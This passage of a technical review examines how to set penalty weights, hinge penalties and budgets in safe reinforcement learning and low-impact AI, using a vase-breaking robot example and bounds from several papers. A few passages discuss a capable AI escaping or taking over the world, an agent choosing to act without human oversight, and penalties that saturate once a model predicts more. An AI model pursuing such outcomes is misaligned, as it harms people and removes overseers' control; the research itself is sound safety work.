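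*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy, including always playing rock, has the same expected winnings. But playing each move a third of the time is the only strategy that an opponent can't exploit by changing theirs. Similarly, the solution to a constrained MDP has to remain good when the weight changes in response to it.

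Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by adding λ to the state and training one policy that is optimal for the penalised problem at every λ. Once the agent is in use, λ rises whenever it exceeds the safety limit and falls whenever the agent is below the limit, so the agent switches between the policies that are optimal for different values of λ.

Suppose the vase example repeats, and after each run λ changes by a tenth of the difference between the penalty and the budget, rising if the penalty is over budget and falling if it is under. In version A, the budget is 4 and λ starts at 0.9. The robot smashes the vase and goes over budget by 2, which raises λ to 1.1. It then takes the detour and comes in under budget by 2, which returns λ to 0.9. The average penalty is 4 and the average reward is 8. In version B, the budget is 2 and λ starts at 1.6. Smashing the vase raises λ to 2, and two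 runs of stopping in the hall return it to 1.6. The average reward is 10/3, which is the constrained optimum, but the robot never takes the detour and still breaks a vase every third run.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where η is the step size for λ and B is the largest amount by which one step's reward can differ from a requirement. They also test the method on a simulated agent that must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements.

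The guarantee covers the sequence of policies as a whole, not each policy in it. If someone freezes λ and keeps the current policy, the agent will either keep smashing the vase or keep taking the detour. Methods that adjust λ during training and deploy only the final policy can fail in the same way. The average of all the policies would work, but averaging the parameters of neural networks doesn't produce a network that behaves like that average.

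### Penalties or constraints

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because some solutions can't be reached with any weight. In their example, the task is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The answer is x = arcsin ε. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives π/2 for every c below 1 and 0 for every c above 1. In the plot of penalty against reward, the possible solutions form an arc that lies below the straight line between its ends, so every point between the ends is unsupported, like the detour in version B.

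With ε = 0.5, tossing a coin to choose between the two ends would meet the limit on average, but the average cosine would be 0.5 instead of 0.87. Whether meeting the limit on average is enough depends on the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues mention models that have to fit within a device's memory, and half the time a coin toss would choose one that doesn't fit.

They also object that a weight makes it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Raising a limit on unsafe responses from 0% to 1% is a visible decision that others can contest. Lowering a weight may have the same effect but looks like routine tuning.

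In one experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a method that adjusts the coefficient automatically, 15 reached it. Accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest to it. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a coefficient that works, so the experiment is evidence that coefficients are hard to tune but doesn't show that no suitable one exists.

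TurnTrout prefers limiting an agent's impact with a penalty rather than a budget, because of diminishing returns. Under a budget, the agent will use whatever impact it is allowed for any gain, however small. Suppose that in version A, going through the vase earned 6.1 instead of 10. With a budget of 6, the robot would smash the vase for an extra 0.1 of reward. With a penalty, it would do so only if λ were below 0.1/4 = 0.025. TurnTrout therefore expects that, as a designer gradually loosens the restriction, catastrophic plans will tend to become optimal later with a penalty than with a budget.

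Version B is an exception because, as λ falls from a high value, the robot goes straight from stopping in the hall to smashing the vase. If the designer instead raises a per-run limit from zero, the robot takes the detour at every limit from 2 up to 6, so the designer can stop there. TurnTrout's argument works best when each extra unit of penalty brings less reward than the one before, which is exactly when the useful policies are supported.

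In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson describes a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A penalty would allow this plan, so Hobson concludes that a constraint is better. TurnTrout replies that utility in the post lies between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, if doing nothing scores at least 0, no optimal plan can have a total penalty above 1/λ, so the weight implies a limit. Hobson's objection still applies if utility is unbounded.

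Penalties are also simpler to use, as Ramirez and colleagues accept, and moderate tuning is often good enough. The designer also doesn't have to set a budget, which is hard to do when the penalty is only a proxy, such as the total AUP penalty a cleaning robot should be allowed. If the designer sets the budget below what any policy can achieve, the constrained problem has no solution, whereas the penalised problem always has one in a finite discounted MDP. Ramirez and colleagues would keep penalties for such proxies and for soft preferences, and use constraints for thresholds that the system must not cross.

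## Weights large enough to rule out unsafe behaviour

A linear penalty charges for every unit of C(π), including the units that a budget would allow. In version A of the vase example with a budget of 4, a weight just above the critical value λ* = 1 therefore makes the robot use only half its budget, and a weight above 3 makes it use none. A hinge penalty charges only for the excess over the budget d, so the agent maximises

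R(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d),

where κ is the weight. The name comes from the shape of the graph, which is flat up to d and then rises in a straight line.

### Charging only for the excess

In version A, the two penalties give these optimal policies, with (reward, penalty) in brackets:

| Weight | Linear penalty | Hinge penalty, budget 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | through (10, 6) | through (10, 6) |
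| 1.5 | around (6, 2) | half through, half around (8, 4) |
| 10 | stop (0, 0) | half through, half around (8, 4) |

The hinge is an exact penalty, meaning that for any κ above λ*, it has the same solutions as the constrained problem. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this for concave rewards and convex costs, provided that some choice stays strictly within the budget. Let R* be the best reward within the budget. If there is no duality gap, R(π) − λ*(C(π) − d) is at most R* for every policy. A policy that exceeds the budget loses κ per unit of excess instead of λ*, so it scores strictly less than R*. A policy within the budget has no penalty, so its score is its reward, which is at most R*.

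*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) also states the result for κ equal to λ*, but it doesn't quite hold there. In version A with κ = 1, smashing the vase every time scores 10 − 2 = 8, the same as the constrained solution.

The proof also requires that there be no duality gap. Suppose the robot in version B has a budget of 2 and can't randomise. Stopping scores 0, the detour scores 3 and going through scores 10 − 4κ, so the detour is optimal once κ exceeds 7/4, although no linear weight could select it. At κ = 1.7, which is above λ* = 5/3, the robot still smashes the vase. The proof doesn't apply here because ruling out randomisation opened a duality gap. Using neural networks can also create a duality gap, because reward and penalty aren't concave and convex functions, respectively, of the network's parameters.

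If the robot can randomise, it smashes the vase in a third of its runs for any κ above 5/3, as it did under the average budget. Penalising each run for its own excess would fix this. A mixture of policies would then score the average of its policies' scores, and the detour would score higher than every mixture once κ exceeds 7/4.

A hinge penalty on the average total isn't a sum of per-step penalties, so we can't add it to the reward and use a standard algorithm unchanged. The agent has to estimate its total penalty as well as the direction that reduces it. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points out that this biases the training signal. For instance, if the true average is exactly on the budget, noisy estimates will be above it about half the time, and the agent is penalized for an excess that doesn't exist.

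Smoother penalties are easier to differentiate but usually aren't exact. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a quadratic penalty typically matches the constrained problem only as its weight goes to infinity. In version A, the penalty κ max(0, C − 4)² grows very slowly just above the budget, while each unit of excess still adds 1 to the reward. The robot therefore exceeds the budget by 1/(2κ), or 0.05 when κ = 10.

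*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a function between the linear and hinge shapes. With x = C(π) − d, the function equals x above the budget and α(exp(x/α) − 1) below it, where α sets the limit on the bonus for staying below budget. The agent still gains by reducing its penalty below the budget, but the gain levels off. With α = 1 and κ = 1.5, the robot in version A settles at an average penalty of about 3.6, which leaves a small safety margin. It stops working only when κ exceeds about 164, compared with 3 for the linear penalty.

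### The hinge in deep reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues build the hinge into proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training method that limits how far each update moves the policy. They compare it with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a linear weight during training, and with CPO and FOCOPS, which derive each update from an approximation to the constrained problem. In AntCircle, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower region. In PointGather, a simpler robot collects apples and avoids bombs. The averages over five training runs were:

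| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | 253.9 | 46.2 | 4.57 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 214.5 | 57.7 | 3.11 | 0.73 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 | 27.7 | 3.49 | 0.48 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 | 34.5 | 3.14 | 0.51 |

On AntCircle, the hinge agent used most of its budget, as the theory predicts, while PPO-Lagrangian left almost half of it unused and got less reward. The hinge agent's lead over FOCOPS on this task is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Zhang and colleagues also rescale the estimated advantages of reward and cost to the same spread, and report that one fixed κ then works well across tasks. This partly solves the problem of units, because κ no longer has to compensate for the scale of each task's reward.

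### When the budget is zero

No policy has a negative total penalty, so with a budget of zero, max(0, C(π) − d) is just C(π) and the linear and hinge penalties coincide. Let R₀ be the highest total reward among policies with zero penalty. A policy with a positive penalty scores less than R₀ whenever

λ > [R(π) − R₀] / C(π).

A weight is therefore large enough if it exceeds the largest value of this ratio. In a finite MDP with at least one zero-penalty policy, the largest ratio is finite, and we only need to check policies that don't randomise.

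The agent's behaviour above the threshold depends on what it can achieve with zero penalty. In version A, only stopping has zero penalty, so the robot does nothing once the weight exceeds the threshold of 6/2 = 3. If we penalise only breakage, the detour has zero penalty and going through has a penalty of 5. R₀ is then 6, the threshold is (10 − 6)/5 = 0.8, and the robot takes the detour at any weight above that, however large. With the same change in version B, the threshold is 1.4 and the robot takes the detour above it, which it did at no weight when the penalty also counted harmless disturbance.

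This is why a designer can often raise a failure penalty, but not a side-effect penalty, without making the optimal policy worse.

The published guarantees bound the ratio without requiring knowledge of every policy. They use an upper bound on the reward an agent can gain by failing and a lower bound on the penalty it incurs.

### How the time to failure sets the penalty

Failure is often inevitable well before it happens. A car that is too close to a pedestrian at too high a speed will hit them even if it brakes at once. Massiani and colleagues call the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever the viability kernel. They assume that once the agent leaves it, failure follows within T steps, whatever the agent does. The discounted penalty for leaving is then at least γ to the power T times p, where p is the failure penalty. They prove that any p above

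p* = [ R_out (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

makes every optimal policy avoid failure from every state in the kernel, and makes it the best policy that does so. Here R_out is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, r_leave is the highest reward for an action that leads outside it, r_stay is the lowest reward for an action that stays inside, and V_min is the lowest total that the best safe policy collects from any state in the kernel.

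Massiani and colleagues illustrate the role of T with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end of the shelf, but earns 1 per second while falling off the near end, until it hits the floor and breaks. If the walk takes 5 seconds, the fall takes 1 second, and rewards t seconds away are multiplied by exp(−t), then a robot at the near end scores −0.99 by walking and 0.63 − 0.37p by falling. It therefore stays on the shelf only if the penalty p exceeds 4.4. If the fall takes 5 seconds, p has to exceed 295 because the penalty is discounted much more heavily. They advise penalising the first sign of inevitable failure, such as leaving the shelf, instead of waiting for the crash.

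The penalty needed also depends on the task reward. In their satellite example, failure means crashing or drifting out of radio range. If the satellite earns a reward only for reaching its target orbit at rest, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns a reward for being at roughly the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can collect reward while flying past on its way to failure. The penalty has to be 136 under a third reward function, which deducts reward for speed and thrust and so discourages safe manoeuvres. The discount factor was 0.6, so rewards more than a few steps ahead counted for little.

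The formula gives a sufficient penalty, which can be higher than the minimum. It also requires the viability kernel, the longest time to failure and the value of the worst safe state. Designers rarely know these, so Massiani and colleagues say that computing the minimum is often impossible. Their proof covers deterministic dynamics and exact value functions, and they leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. The assumption about T can also fail, because in many smooth models of physical systems a state just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to reach failure.

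*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* gives a bound that needs less information, for the variant in which an unsafe state traps the agent and costs p at every later step. Suppose that rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. Such an action earns at most r_max for H steps and then −p forever, while staying safe earns at least r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted totals gives

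p > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

(H has to include the unsafe action itself. The paper's definition starts counting one step later, so its printed bound can be slightly too small.)

For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10. The per-step penalty then has to exceed 1/0.99¹⁰ − 1 = 0.106. Applied at every step forever, a penalty of 0.106 is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 on arrival. The bound is tight if the safe policy earns nothing and the unsafe one earns 1 on each of its ten steps, because the discounted rewards and the discounted penalty at the bound then both total 9.56. With H = 100, the per-step penalty has to exceed 1.73. With γ = 0.9 as well, it has to exceed 37,600.

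The paper's algorithm recomputes p during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. It uses H = 10 in every experiment because this worked slightly better than H = 5. The guarantee therefore depends on a guess that no failure takes longer than ten steps to develop. The theory also covers an agent that predicts a set of possible next states and plans for the worst of them. In practice, planning for the worst was too cautious and hurt exploration, so the algorithm averages over its predictions instead.

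### Learning the penalty during training

*ROSARL* allows for chance, and calls a policy safe if it has the lowest possible probability of ending in an unsafe state. Its tasks have no discounting and end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. For rewards between R_MIN and R_MAX, the "Minmax penalty" is the reward

min{ R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) D/K }

for entering an unsafe state. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy that eventually finishes. K, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. For each pair of policies, take the starting state where their chances differ most. K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. (We have to leave out pairs that are equally safe everywhere, or K would often be zero.)

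The Minmax penalty is again the ratio of the possible gain in reward to the increase in the chance of failure. An agent can gain at most about D(R_MAX − R_MIN) by choosing a less safe policy, and from some state this raises its chance of failure by at least K. Giving failure any reward below the Minmax penalty therefore makes the optimal policy safe. In a deterministic task, K is 1. If K is only 0.1, the penalty has to be ten times as large for the same diameter.

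A penalty milder than the Minmax penalty can still produce a safe policy, although *ROSARL* also states that it always leads to an unsafe one. Suppose an agent can step either onto a goal with a reward of 1 or into lava, and all other rewards are between 0 and 1. The Minmax penalty for the lava is −1, but a penalty of −0.5 is enough to make the agent avoid it.

Calculating D and K would require examining every policy, so the algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's existing estimates of state values. It records the lowest and highest so far, and uses the lowest minus the highest as the reward for entering an unsafe state. This amounts to assuming K = 1. In a random environment, accidental failures lower the value estimates, which makes the penalty harsher. The penalty never becomes milder, so one badly overestimated value can inflate it for the rest of training. *An Unreasonably Simple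 Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same rule as a method that adds no settings to tune.

In *ROSARL*'s grid experiment, the agent had to get around a wall to a goal without entering lava. It earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and with probability 0.25 a random action replaced the one it chose. The researchers compared fixed lava rewards from −5 to 0 with the learned penalty, using 10,000 episodes per run and averaging over 70 runs. Agents with small penalties fell into the lava more often, and those with large penalties took longer to learn. The learned penalty kept the failure rate low without taking the longest to train. When the probability of a random action rose from 0 to 0.5, the learned penalty grew, but the failure rate also rose because the agent started next to the lava and no policy could avoid all the risk.

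The continuous-control experiment used a modified navigation task from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments. Any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1, and episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. Averaged over 10 runs, the learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate compared with three baselines: the same training method without it, and a Lagrangian version and CPO, each with a cost limit of zero. The baselines earned higher returns, partly because agents were also rewarded for moving towards the goal, and their episodes were short because they often crashed. The main comparison shows that −1 was too small, but not that learning the penalty works better than choosing a larger one by hand, because it didn't include a larger fixed penalty. In a second task, with one large pillar to avoid, adding random actions had little effect on the failure rate over 5 runs.

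The method covers only unsafe states that end the run, and it treats them all as equally bad. *ROSARL* acknowledges that breaking a vase and hitting a baby call for different penalties.

### When every policy carries some risk

If no policy is free of risk, a larger weight can make the optimal policy worse. Suppose each failure incurs a penalty of λ, going through the vase always fails, and the detour fails twice in 1,000 runs. Stopping in the hall fails once in 1,000 runs because someone trips over the robot. With the rewards of version A, the detour is optimal for weights between about 4 and 6/0.001 = 6,000. Above that, stopping is optimal, so the robot gives up the task to avoid one failure in 1,000 runs. Massiani and colleagues expect this problem, and suggest limiting the risk instead when the agent can't be certain of avoiding failure.

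Even when a perfectly safe policy exists, the weight needed to make it optimal may be infinite. Suppose an agent can choose any failure probability q and gains √q of reward by accepting it. The ratio of gain to risk is 1/√q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero. With a weight of λ, the best choice is q = 1/(4λ²), so a weight of 10 leaves a risk of 0.25%, and the risk stays above zero at every finite weight.

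Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, exclude such cases by assumption. In their model, an AI agent either acts on its own or asks for help, while a human either trusts it or oversees it. Both pay λ whenever the agent carries out an unsafe action, c_ask when it asks and c_over when the human oversees. They assume a margin η > 0, such that every pair of policies that isn't perfectly safe has at least a probability η of ever producing an unsafe action. They conclude that the best pair of policies is safe if

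λ > (c_ask + c_over) / [(1 − γ)η].

The numerator divided by 1 − γ is the most that constant asking and oversight can reduce the return, and λη is meant to be the smallest penalty for an unsafe pair. But the proof doesn't discount late violations. If an unsafe action can come as late as step T, the smallest discounted penalty is λη·γ^T, so the bound needs a factor of γ^T in its denominator, like the bound from Massiani and colleagues.

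The margin assumption is also stronger than necessary for a finite problem. It only has to hold for policies that don't randomise, and in a finite problem it always does, though η may be very small. A policy that randomises can violate the assumption, because taking an unsafe action with a tiny probability can make the risk tiny. But the gain shrinks in proportion to the risk, so the ratio of gain to risk doesn't grow.

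In their grid-world experiment, Overman and Bayati set λ = 50, both costs to 0.1, and γ = 0.99. Even without a correction for late violations, the formula requires λ > 20/η, so λ = 50 guarantees safety only if every unsafe pair of policies has more than a 40% chance of a violation. Nevertheless, the measured rate at which the trained pair entered lava fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations. Each measurement used 50 runs, which is too few to rule out a violation rate of a few per cent.

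### The practical cost of very large penalties

Because the bounds are hard to compute and larger weights also satisfy them, a designer might choose a very large weight. This makes training harder, even where it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and badly scaled problems, and recommend the smallest penalty that still rules out unsafe behaviour.

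An agent explores poorly if a few early accidents lead it to assign very low values to everything near the hazard, because it then stops collecting the experience that would correct those estimates. Learning is slow under large penalties in *ROSARL*'s lava grid, which shows that this problem occurs even in a small environment.

Large penalties also widen the range of values a network has to represent. In the shelf example with a 5-second fall, values run from 0 down to about −295. An estimate accurate to 0.1% of that range could be off by 0.3. At the near end of the shelf, walking to the goal is only 0.007 better than standing still forever, so an error of that size could easily hide the difference.

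Rare failures with large penalties make gradients noisy, and *CSPO* links this noise to overly conservative behaviour. Suppose a run fails with probability 1% and each failure incurs a penalty of 1,000. The average penalty is 10 per run, but the standard deviation across runs is about 100, and it doubles if the weight doubles. An average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 10, as large as the mean it estimates. About 37% of such batches contain no failure, so the agent receives no penalty in some updates and a large one in others.

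A hinge penalty has another source of error, because each update predicts the new policy's cost from states the old policy visited. Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from this approximation grows in proportion to κ and to the square root of a measure of how far the policy moves. A larger κ therefore requires smaller steps. Their algorithm can start with a modest κ and gradually raise it up to a cap.

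Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, avoid large penalty weights. They treat the rule that failure must never happen as the limit of a constrained MDP with a zero budget or infinite costs, and enforce it with a filter that replaces any action leading out of the largest safe set. They prove that an agent trained and deployed with a perfect filter can approach the performance of the best policy that never fails, and they observed no violations during training on simulated robot tasks. However, building the filter requires knowing which states are safe, which is much of the information designers lack when they try to calculate a sufficient penalty.

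## Whether some weight is both safe and useful

If a penalty covers every side effect, an enormous weight λ makes the agent do nothing. The natural plan is to start with such a weight and lower it until the agent begins to work. This can succeed only if there is a safe and useful range of λ, where the optimal policy avoids unacceptable outcomes and still does the task acceptably.

In the vase example, suppose that breaking the vase is unacceptable and that any reward of at least 1 is good enough. Version A then has a safe and useful range of λ, from 1 to 3. Version B has none, because the robot switches directly from standing in the hall to breaking the vase as λ falls past 5/3. At λ = 5 the robot stands still in both versions, so a designer who can only watch it cannot tell which version it is.

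### Two objections to lowering the weight

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worry about AI systems so capable that a harmless-sounding goal could end in disaster. Shutting down the internet, for example, is one way of filtering spam. They consider giving such a system the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u rewards the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ plays the role of λ. One of their measures compares the world in which the AI runs with the world in which it never came on, using millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of these.

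They then consider lowering μ from a very large value, but doubt that this is safe. Nobody has much idea what μ should be, so nobody knows how fast to lower it. A designer might take a million steps through values at which the AI does nothing, then jump over all the safe values to a dangerous one on the next step.

They think a more fundamental problem is that there may be no safe value of μ. People who notice that the AI has done something may report and discuss it, which could affect AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. If the AI can predict such consequences, every useful action has a large impact, so the AI either does nothing or has a large impact, whatever the value of μ.

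Smaller steps deal with the first problem but not the second. In version B, where the detour lies below the line joining the other two policies, smaller steps only delay when the vase breaks.

Armstrong and Levinstein's own solution is to exempt the intended effects from the penalty. In one example, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each calculates its impact as if the other were switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so giving the correct coordinate counts as having almost no impact, while escaping and taking over the world still counts as having a large one.

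The same idea fixes version B. The robot can't do its job without opening the door, so suppose the designer exempts this from the penalty. The detour's (reward, penalty) becomes (3, 1), and going through becomes (10, 5). The detour is then optimal for λ between 7/4 and 3, although it wasn't optimal for any weight before. But the designer has to know which effects to exempt, and the penalty no longer protects against harmful forms of those effects. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if they exempt the content of an AI's messages, the messages may be dangerous.

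### Lowering by subtraction or by division

Lindner and colleagues state the objection about jumps more precisely. If a designer lowers λ by a fixed amount each time, the search may always jump from a weight that produces inaction straight to one that produces unsafe behaviour. In version A, a designer who starts at 10 and subtracts 3.3 each time tries 10, 6.7, 3.4 and 0.1. The robot stands still at the first three weights and smashes the vase at 0.1.

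In version A, a step of less than 2 couldn't miss the range, but only because the range is 2 wide. If the designer measured reward in units ten times as large, the range would run from 0.1 to 0.3, and a step of 1.9 could easily skip it.

Dividing λ by a constant avoids this dependence on units. The upper end of the range is three times the lower end whatever units we use for reward and penalty, so repeatedly dividing by any number less than 3 can't skip over the range. Division is also fast, since twenty halvings reduce λ by a factor of about a million. The designer needs some assurance, before training, that the two ends are at least a certain factor apart.

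### Turner's buffer theorem

TurnTrout's post gives such an assurance. It considers a finite set of plans, each with a utility (total reward) and an impact (total penalty), and scores each plan as utility − impact/R, where R is how much impact the agent will accept per unit of utility. Since R already stands for total reward in this report, we restate the post's results in terms of λ, which is 1 divided by the post's R.

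Let λ_cat be a weight above which no catastrophic plan can be optimal, and λ_good a weight below which the optimal plan has at least satisfactory utility. These may be cautious estimates rather than exact breakpoints. The plans are α-buffered, for some α > 0, if

λ_good / λ_cat ≥ 1 + α.

For example, if α = 1, the top of the safe and useful range of λ is at least twice the bottom, so a designer who starts above the range and repeatedly halves λ can't skip over it.

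The post's Theorem 11 calculates the two weights from a few bounds. Let I_cat be the lowest impact of any catastrophe, and I_good the highest impact of any satisfactory plan. (We can ignore plans that have a better alternative with no more impact.) Let u_floor be the lowest utility that counts as satisfactory, u_good the utility of the best satisfactory plan, and u_max and u_min the highest and lowest utilities of any plan. Then

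λ_cat = (u_max − u_min) / I_cat

λ_good = (u_good − u_floor) / I_good,

and the plans are α-buffered if

(I_cat / I_good) × (u_good − u_floor) / (u_max − u_min) ≥ 1 + α.

If utility runs from 0 to 1, this takes just four numbers.

The post derives the theorem from the weights at which pairs of plans tie, but we can also prove it directly. When λ > λ_cat, a catastrophe scores at most u_max − λI_cat, which is less than u_min. Doing nothing has no impact and scores at least u_min, so no catastrophe is optimal. When λ < λ_good, the best satisfactory plan scores at least u_good − λI_good, which is more than u_floor. Impact is never negative, so a plan with utility below u_floor also scores below u_floor. The optimal plan therefore has at least satisfactory utility.

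The proof requires that doing nothing has zero impact and that u_good is the utility of a plan the agent can carry out. The formal statement in the post requires only some plan within a satisfactory interval, which isn't enough. If the designer of version A called any reward from 1 to 9 satisfactory and used 9 as u_good, the formula would give λ_good = 8/2 = 4. But at λ = 3.5 the robot stays in the hall, because the detour earns only 6.

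### The theorem applied to the vase

In version A, suppose that going through the vase is the catastrophe and the floor is still 1. Then I_cat = 6, I_good = 2, u_good = 6, u_max = 10 and u_min = 0. The theorem gives λ_cat = 10/6 = 5/3 and λ_good = 5/2, so it guarantees that every weight between 5/3 and 5/2 is safe and useful. This interval is well inside the true range of 1 to 3.

The guaranteed factor is 1.5, so α = 0.5. If the designer starts at λ = 100 and divides by 1.5 each time, λ reaches 2.6 after nine divisions and the robot takes the detour. In version B, the theorem gives λ_cat = 5/3 and λ_good = (3 − 1)/2 = 1. No weight is both above 5/3 and below 1, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee that a safe and useful weight exists.

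TurnTrout also gives a refined bound, which compares the catastrophe with a satisfactory plan instead of with doing nothing:

λ_cat = (u_max − u_floor) / (I_cat − I_good).

The post says that this bound is always tighter, but that's true only if

I_cat / I_good > (u_max − u_min) / (u_floor − u_min).

In version A, the right side is 10 and the left side is 3, so the refined bound does worse and requires λ to be above 9/4.

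This bound does worse because it compares the catastrophe with the least rewarding plan that would be acceptable, even though a better plan is available. Replacing u_floor with u_good gives (10 − 6)/(6 − 2) = 1, which is the true breakpoint. The proof still works, and the new bound is tighter than the simple bound whenever the simple bound guarantees any range.

| Bound for version A | λ above | λ below | Factor |
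| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 5/3 | 5/2 | 1.5 |
| Refined, as in the post | 9/4 | 5/2 | 1.11 |
| Refined, using u_good | 1 | 5/2 | 2.5 |
| True range | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The post also has a slip in its main numerical example. Utility runs from 0 to 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of the reasonable plans, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by 0.3 in utility. The simple criterion gives 10 × 0.3 = 3, so α = 2, which matches the post. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, the refined criterion gives 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5. The post calls this 4.5-buffering, but by its own definition 1 + α = 4.5, so α = 3.5. Anyone using the post's figure would divide λ by 5.5 at each step, but the theorem only supports dividing by 4.5.

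### How large a gap the theorem needs

The theorem's guarantee depends on how much more impact catastrophes have than satisfactory plans. If the satisfactory plans span 30% of the range of utilities, the theorem guarantees something only when every catastrophe has more than 3.3 times their impact. If the plans span 5%, the factor is 20.

A designer would have to establish this for every catastrophe, including those nobody has thought of. TurnTrout accepts that the reasoning will be informal, but argues that it is at least about the right quantity, whereas designers might otherwise just hope the penalty is severe enough. I_cat and I_good are also easier to think about than λ, since they don't require a list of all the available plans.

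This answers the objection about jumps if the gap exists, but not Armstrong and Levinstein's more fundamental objection, which in effect denies that it does. If people's reactions give every useful action an enormous impact, the ratio of I_cat to I_good is close to 1 and the theorem doesn't guarantee a weight that is both safe and useful. So the disagreement is about whether anyone can build an impact measure that scores ordinary useful work far below disaster.

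The theorem also requires a limit on utility, as TurnTrout said in reply to Donald Hobson's example of a plan with astronomical utility. Suppose a flaw in the reward function makes smashing the vase worth 100 in version A. Then λ_cat rises to 16.7, far above λ_good, and the robot no longer takes the detour at any weight. It smashes the vase at every weight below 16.7 and stands still above it.

A cap on utility helps most if safe plans can reach it. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be bounded, with values near its maximum that aren't too hard to reach. If the designer of version A caps the total reward at 6, smashing the vase earns no more than the detour and incurs a higher penalty. The detour is then optimal for every λ between 0 and 3, so the lower danger zone disappears.

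A budget needs no such limit. TurnTrout notes in reply to Hobson that the least impactful catastrophe only has to have 1 + α times the impact of the first reasonable plan, ignoring any plan that has a better alternative with no more impact. This ratio is 6/2 = 3 in both versions of the vase example, which is why gradually raising a per-run budget led to the detour even in version B.

### Penalties that misjudge harm

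The theorem assumes that every catastrophe has a high penalty. If the penalty in version A counted only the door and not the broken vase, going through would have totals of (10, 1). The robot would then smash the vase at every weight below 10 and stand still at every weight above it, so this one oversight would leave no weight that is both safe and useful.

Lindner and colleagues give a more realistic case, an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward in proportion to production and receives a penalty for the mass of its waste, whether the waste is oxygen or poison. Suppose a toxic reaction earns 10 and makes 2 tonnes of waste, while a harmless one earns 9 and makes 4 tonnes. The toxic reaction earns more and makes less waste, so the system uses it at every λ below 5 and shuts the plant down above that. A budget wouldn't help, since the toxic reaction fits within any budget that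 allows the harmless one. The only remedy is a penalty that distinguishes poison from oxygen, which means the designer must again specify which effects are bad.

In a chaotic environment, there may be no weight that is both safe and useful, even if the penalty covers every catastrophe. When small disturbances grow quickly, almost any action leads to a very different future from doing nothing, and so has a high penalty. Lindner and colleagues expect an agent in such an environment to do nothing except at small λ, where the penalty may be too weak to prevent harm. Better predictions make this worse, because the agent foresees more of the changes it causes. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all outside disturbances, instead of comparing two particular futures.

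In the extreme case the penalty saturates, which means every action gets the maximum penalty. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a website about AI alignment and other technical subjects, describes a penalty that counts how many variables an action affects. Every action has at least a tiny effect on everything it can reach, so all actions get the same penalty and the AI chooses as if there were none. If going anywhere in version A had a penalty of 6, the detour would have totals of (6, 6) and going through would have (10, 6). The robot would smash the vase below λ = 5/3 and stand still above that weight. If standing still also had a penalty of 6, the robot would smash the vase at every weight.

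Arbital adds that saturation could begin after training. An AI with a crude model of the world foresees few consequences, so the penalty distinguishes well between its options. If its model later improves enough for the AI to predict that everything affects everything else, the penalty stops distinguishing between them, and a weight that was safe in training is no longer safe.

Some of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures of the penalty R have an upper limit, although they write that R has none. One measure is the largest change in the probability of any combination of the billions of facts, and a probability can't change by more than 1. If a useful plan changes one of these probabilities by 0.5, no catastrophe can have a penalty more than twice as large.

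### Where to start

A buffer determines how quickly to lower λ but not where to begin. TurnTrout illustrates this with a team that has proved a buffer of α = 1 and plans to start at λ = 1. The team has no guarantee that λ = 1 is safe, because it might already be below the range.

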